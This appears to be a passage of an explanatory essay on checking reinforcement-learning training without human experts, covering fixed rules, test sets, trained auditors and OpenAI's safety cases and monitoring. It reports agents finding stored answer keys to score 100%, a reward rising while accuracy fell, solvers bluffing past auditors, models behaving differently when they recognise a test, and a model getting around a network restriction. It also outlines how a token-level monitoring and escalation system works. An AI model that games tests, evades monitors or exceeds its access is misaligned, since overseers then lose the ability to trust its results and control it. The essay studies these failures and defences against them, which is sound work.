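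Almost all of that saving depends on the 90% figure, which developers can measure on known kinds of failure. If the policy fails in a new way, the screen might flag hardly any cases, and the expert would have 330 clean responses that provide no evidence about that failure.

### Tests and fixed rules in place of an expert

Software can check every response when people can specify in advance what would be wrong. Unit tests work this way, and so did Zhou's judge, which had to commit to its own answer before seeing whether the policy's matched. Wahi uses such checks to limit the authority of an AI judge. One model proposes a change to an agent's instructions, and software applies it only if the judge, a second model, approves it and it also passes a set of fixed rules.

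Because of this order of authority, a proposal cannot override the rules, however persuasive it is. The system also re-runs its tests after each change and keeps the change only if the pass rate has not fallen. Some of the tests are canary cases, which no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Wahi added them because agents in an earlier version had found stored answer keys and scored 100%, when they could solve only 68% of the cases.

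Fixed rules enforce any mistakes written into them. Wahi describes a fault that reversed some of the reference decisions made by human contract reviewers. The system then deleted correct compliance rules from an agent's instructions because deleting them improved agreement with the faulty references. An expert reading the deleted rules could have seen that something was wrong, but the change was certain to pass the tests.

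Small test sets are also weaker evidence than they seem. Several of Wahi's sets have about 17 cases, and even a perfect score on 17 randomly chosen cases is consistent with a failure rate of up to 16%. Verma (2026) reports in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500. At around 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 samples and 4 with 500.

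Tests lose much of their value as an independent check once they become the reward. All of Verma's main experiments used rewards a program could calculate, and in one of them the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A developer with 1,000 good tests may therefore do better to train on some of them and keep the rest hidden from the policy and from any agent tuning the run.

### Trained auditors

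Another substitute for the expert is an auditor, a second model that learns to find the policy's mistakes. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train the auditor alongside the policy, which they call the solver. Their theory comes from the economics of law enforcement, in which people weigh the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the penalty.

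The theory predicts that an auditor will check less as the solver improves. Suppose the auditor earns 1 point for catching a wrong answer, loses 0.5 for flagging a correct one, and pays 0.1 for each check. If the solver is right with probability $p$, a check is worth on average

$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.9 - 1.5p$$

Once the solver is right more than 60% of the time, checking loses the auditor points, so training teaches it to stop checking. The solver can then bluff without being caught. Suppose the solver earns 1 point for an answer that nobody faults and −1 for one that the auditor catches, and bluffing earns it an extra 0.4 points, perhaps because earlier training rewarded persuasive answers. Honesty earns the solver more than bluffing only if the auditor checks more than $0.4 / 2 = 20\%$ of answers.

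The solver and auditor are in balance when the solver is right 60% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of its answers. If the solver's penalty is raised from −1 to −3, the auditor checks only 10% of answers at the new balance, and the solver is still right 60% of the time because its accuracy depends on the auditor's rewards. Giving the auditor 5 points for each error it catches would raise the solver's accuracy to 89%. In practice, training may never settle at this balance, which Agarwal and colleagues show is generally unstable.

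Their solution is to adjust the rewards between rounds of training. People first assign a value to each outcome: 1 for a correct answer that the auditor doesn't flag, 0.5 for a mistake it catches, 0.1 when the solver declines to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a mistake the auditor misses. After each round, software measures the average value on separate problems and picks one of eight sets of rewards for the next.

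They tested this on programming problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both solver and auditor. The auditor could challenge a program by writing a single test that it expected the program to fail. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the solver got wrong fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards or when the solver trained without an auditor.

Some of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On a separate set of 400 problems, it gave a wrong program for 57%, compared with 84% for the model trained on a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

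The experiment also doesn't show that an auditor can replace an independent check. Known tests decided whether each program was correct, and the rewards for both models depended on the results. The auditor learned to find mistakes because these tests could confirm them independently. For an essay, a person or another AI judge would have to confirm the mistakes, and the solver and auditor could both learn an AI judge's errors. Each expert check would probably be more useful here than in ordinary labelling, because it could help train an auditor that then reads thousands of responses. Nobody has yet measured how many checks training the auditor would take.

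### Safety cases for training runs

Expert checks are most useful when someone has to act on the results before training continues. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers do the same. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

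Under the new proposal, the people who want to continue a run would have to present evidence that it is safe. In ordinary release testing, the people with doubts have to make the case for stopping. OpenAI's testers had to argue against the GPT-4o update with only a feeling that it was slightly off.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports several guidelines that concern the reward signal. Both AI agents and people should review the training data, and graders should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally allowed. Developers should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block the run. This matters for any sampling of responses, since a model that recognises a test can behave well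 in the sample and differently elsewhere.

Other guidelines cover containment and monitoring. The Indian Express lists secure test environments, tamper-proof records of the agents' activity, and an alert system that contacts staff and can pause the run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not later use of the model.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the proposal also says that several senior managers should review the safety case, each with a veto that can stop the run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If a model turns out to be misaligned, developers should be able to trace everything it was used for, including data generation and grading. In a pipeline with AI judges, this would let them find and remove the labels a faulty judge had produced.

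OpenAI had already used parts of this approach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until smaller runs had provided more evidence of alignment. It makes sense to look for faults in smaller runs, but they produce different policies, so finding no faults in a sample from one is weak evidence about the large run.

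OpenAI's monitoring system shows one way to ration human attention. Classifiers that need little computing power inspect every token the model generates and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, and only likely violations of critical security limits reach the staff. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour, so it would not flag a reward model that overrates confident answers.

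Stopping a run also requires a mechanism that works quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around a network restriction in September. The company has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The system serves the same purpose as the cord that Ziegler and colleagues wanted for their labellers, but somebody still has to recognise the problem and give the command.

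By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. The remaining weakness is that the company both writes and reviews its safety cases, and loses time and money if a model fails review. It has therefore brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards.

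The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. If OpenAI won't formally confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that this limited its conclusions.

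Other developers are not obliged to follow any of this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, describes a further proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability level. The test for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open how these limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.
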